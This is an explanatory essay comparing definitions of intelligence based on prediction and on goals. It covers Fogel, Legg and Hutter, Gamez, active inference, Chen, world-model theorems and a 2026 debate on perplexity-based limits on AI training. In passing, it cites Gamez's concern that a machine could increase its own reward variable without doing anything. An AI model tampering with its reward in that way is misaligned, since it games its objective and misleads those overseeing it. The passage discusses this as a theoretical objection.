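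Developers then usually train the model toward goals. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested this step on its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model trained on text and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, without showing it human solutions at this stage. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

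It is less clear whether the reward taught the model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) let models make many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the versions trained only on text solved as many problems as the rewarded versions, or more. The reward seems mostly to have made those models much more likely to give good answers they could already produce. By Fogel's definition that is still a large gain in intelligence, because the definition concerns the response a system selects, and a system that finds a solution once in 200 attempts can make little use of it without knowing which attempt was right.

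Later models went beyond known human solutions. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". People had failed to settle the question for eighty years, so the result comes close to meeting the strict criterion Fogel considered in 1967.

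Fogel was therefore right that human ability does not limit what machines can do, and AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do better without human examples. But a machine can also start by copying people and then surpass them. The OpenAI model started with much more knowledge than Fogel's finite-state machines because it learned from human text, including the mathematics in which Erdős had posed the question.

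## Does intelligence need prediction, goals or both?

Many later definitions of intelligence keep only one of Fogel's two parts, prediction and goals. Some require a system to achieve goals by any means, while others measure only how well it predicts. A few require both, as Fogel did.

### Goals without prediction

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence have in common and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They list David Fogel's restatement among five earlier definitions with clear connections to their own, but don't describe it as a source.

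They could not assume that every agent understands instructions, so they convey goals as an animal trainer does, with rewards. After each action, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. An agent π then has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. As in Solomonoff's theory, each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

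Deep Blue does badly on this measure, as it did under David Fogel's definition. Chess takes a long program to describe, so it has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do almost nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation. That seems right for a measure of breadth, but it means skill in any single complicated environment adds almost nothing to the score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

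Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence has no term for prediction, and they say they don't care whether an agent's internal workings look intelligent. But prediction often helps an agent earn more reward. In one of their examples, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there earns a small reward at once. Climbing earns nothing at first, but climbing and then sliding down on the next turn earns more than five times as much as resting for both turns. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that estimates the next two rewards climbs.

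AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, giving simpler ones more weight. It then works through all the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. This is Fogel's definition taken to its limit, although no real computer could run it. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes Hutter's framework as extending the theory of induction of Solomonoff, Fogel's critic, to agents that act. AIXI shows that the best possible agent predicts, but it leaves open whether an agent must predict to be merely good.

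### Prediction without goals

Gamez took the opposite approach in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) and measured prediction alone. His measure compares the probabilities an agent assigns to its own future internal states, such as sensor readings, with the actual probabilities. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete mismatch scores 0. He adds up these scores over all the situations the agent can tell apart, giving more credit for complex predictions and less for a second environment that resembles the first.

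Gamez tried this on a simulated agent in a maze. The agent could turn, jump forward and sense whether the squares around it were empty, walls or rewards. The program first tried every move from every location to find the true probabilities, and then the agent explored and learned. At first the agent gave every possible reading the same probability. If there are three possible readings and a wall is certain, that guess scores about 0.35, and the score rises to 1 once the agent has learned that the wall is there. The agent only had to predict the rewards, so it gained nothing by collecting them.

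He had several reasons for leaving goals out. People have many goals, such as drinking beer, that take little intelligence to achieve. A machine could set itself goals that it cannot fail to reach, or increase its own reward variable without doing anything. If two agents both work out how to move a heavy rock but only one is strong enough to do it, a measure based on success would rate the strong one as more intelligent.

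Most of these objections apply to practical tests more than to Legg and Hutter's formula. In the formula, the environment sets the rewards, so an agent cannot choose easy goals or reward itself. Legg and Hutter also define an agent only by its choices, so its muscles count as part of the environment. Fogel's definition can also handle the rock example, because it requires a suitable response, which for a weak agent might be to fetch help.

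Gamez's measure has a problem that a goal would help to solve. He admits that a system could fill its memory with counters that go up by one at every step, predict them perfectly and earn a high score. He suggests giving more weight to internal states connected to the environment. But plenty of facts about the environment are as useless as a counter, so something still has to determine which predictions are worth making, as the payoff function did in Fogel's programs.

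Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence without a goal would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. The maze experiment shows that the first claim is too strong, since an observer can check the agent's forecasts. The second claim is harder to refute, because a forecast has no consequences until somebody acts on it.

### Joining the two

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the mismatch between what an agent expects and what it observes. These expectations include the outcomes the agent prefers. A person "expects" to be warm, so when she feels cold she can remove the mismatch by putting on a coat. An agent choosing between plans favors those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the ones it prefers. It also favors plans that will reduce its uncertainty, which Fogel's machines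 could not do.

Preferences and forecasts still have different functions in active inference, although it appears to turn goals into predictions. A shivering person forecasts that she will stay cold unless she does something. Her "expectation" of warmth is a standard for choosing actions, and changing it would change her behavior even if all her forecasts stayed the same. Critics have asked why an agent that avoids surprise doesn't shut itself in a dark, silent room. The usual reply, that people don't expect to live in dark rooms, relies on a preference. In Fogel's terms, active inference still has a payoff function, written as a set of probabilities.

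The definition closest to Fogel's comes from *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, January 2026), which defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction." Chen calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis and reaches it after reviewing six other definitions. In Chen's view, defining intelligence as prediction alone explains a lot, but it would give two people the same rating if both foresaw rain and only one took an umbrella. In another example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out at harvest time. Their forecasts are equally good, but Chen considers the second person more intelligent because she gained more from hers.

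Chen's bibliography has no entry for Fogel. It does include *Universal Intelligence*, but that paper quotes David Fogel's definition, which leaves out prediction. Chen therefore seems to have combined prediction and goals independently.

Fogel allowed any objective as the measure of success, while Chen requires a benefit to the agent or to something it values. Chen concludes that today's commercial AI agents are not intelligent, partly because they have no concept of their own benefit. Fogel's definition works better for machines, because who benefits from a choice has little to do with how well the machine chose. Chen also requires accurate predictions but makes an exception for agents that predict poorly and think of many possible actions. Fogel doesn't need that exception, because he never specified how accurate a prediction must be.

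| Definition | Does it require prediction? | Does it require a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Fogel | Yes | Yes, but any goal will do |
| David Fogel | No | Yes, in a range of environments |
| Legg and Hutter | No, but the ideal agent predicts | Yes, in the form of rewards |
| Gamez | Yes | No |
| Active inference | Yes | Yes, in the form of expected outcomes |
| Chen | Yes, and it must be accurate | Yes, a benefit to the agent or to what it values |

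### Is prediction necessary?

The argument for requiring prediction is that a response's suitability depends on its consequences, so a system that chooses well must have some way to predict them. Chen goes too far in adding that an agent without predictions would in effect act at random. A thermostat, for example, responds usefully without predicting anything.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought robots could do a great deal with reactions of this kind. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model. A robot doesn't need to remember or predict where a chair is if it can look again a moment later. Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviors, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, without a central map. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues acknowledge that later systems trained without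 explicit models have largely supported his view.

Brooks's approach of looking again seems weakest where an action has delayed effects. It works when mistakes do little harm and there is time to correct them. It is less help to a driver deciding whether to overtake, because the driver sees the result only after making the choice.

Richens and colleagues made this idea precise. They proved that an agent capable of pursuing many goals over several steps must contain a world model, even if nobody designed it to have one. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

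- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent has at least two possible actions and takes its goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice between such sequences.
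- For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

An observer can then work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a door sometimes sticks. The observer lets a robot choose whether its goal for the next 20 pushes is for the door to open at most 10 times or more than 10 times, then repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 10. If the robot's preference changes at around 14, the door opens on about 70 percent of pushes.

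If the true probability is *P*, the error in the recovered estimate is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For an event that happens half the time and an agent at least 90 percent as successful as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.37 if the agent can handle goals with 5 sub-goals, 0.11 with 51 and 0.05 with 201. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models.

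Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The exception is an agent that looks only one step ahead. A second theorem shows that even an optimal one need not contain any information about how likely each result is, because it only has to pick the best action. If pushing is the best way to open a door, the agent should push whether that works 90 percent of the time or 60. Many of Fogel's experiments required looking only one step ahead, because each output received its payoff immediately. His one-state machine that always output "not prime" did well without a model. His work on controlling unknown machines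 was different, since getting the desired output could take several inputs in a row.

The theorem does not fully refute Brooks. It proves that the agent's choices contain a model, but not that the agent consults one. An agent that looked up every response in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could extract a model from the table. Brooks mainly objected to building explicit representations, and an agent without them can still contain a model in this sense.

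The term "world model" has also become very broad. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people can view even a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing one. Such a claim can mean very little. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but Richens and colleagues point out that, under that theorem, a rule that always gives the same response would count as a model. The 2025 theorem sets a higher standard, because an observer must be able to recover the environment's actual probabilities.

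This result brings the two Fogels' definitions closer together. David's definition leaves out prediction, but a system that meets a wide enough variety of multi-step goals will contain a predictive model. The theorem covers many goals in a single environment, though, while David's definition refers to a range of environments. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt partly fills this gap by showing that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a model of what causes what. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that cannot observe everything.

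### Is prediction sufficient?

Anyone who has handled a Rubik's Cube can predict exactly what a turn will do, but few people can solve the puzzle without learning a method. Twenty turns are always enough, but with 18 possible turns at each step, there are more than 10²⁵ sequences of that length. Someone who can predict the result of any one of them still needs a way to find one that works. Gamez argues that an agent with perfect predictions could plan the actions most likely to achieve its goals, but it would also need a good way to search for those actions. Fogel calls this step "translation", which makes it sound easier than it often is.

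The question became relevant to AI policy in November 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely word fragments. Pachocki also called for industry-wide limits on AI development based on this measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

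OpenAI's figures suggest that prediction matters a great deal. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The reported loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to resolve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

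Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable (Anthropic, December 2026, "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier"). He compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904. They score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, The Rupture Brief reports. The difference in scores arose after initial training on text, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering.

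This is good evidence that predicting text is not sufficient, since two models that predicted text equally well differed in what they could do. It is weaker evidence about prediction in general, because reinforcement learning may also have made o1 better at predicting which lines of reasoning would succeed. A test of the model before that training could not have measured this improvement.

Perplexity also ignores what a prediction is worth, a weakness Fogel saw in conventional measures of error. Suppose a program consists of 99 routine fragments and one that determines whether it works. One model assigns a probability of 90 percent to each correct routine fragment and 50 percent to the correct decisive one. Another assigns 92.1 percent and 5 percent. Their average losses are almost identical, but the first model is ten times as likely to get the decisive fragment right.

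Kaplan also warned that if companies limited only the initial training, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous. They could then keep improving how well their models pursue goals without making them better at predicting text.
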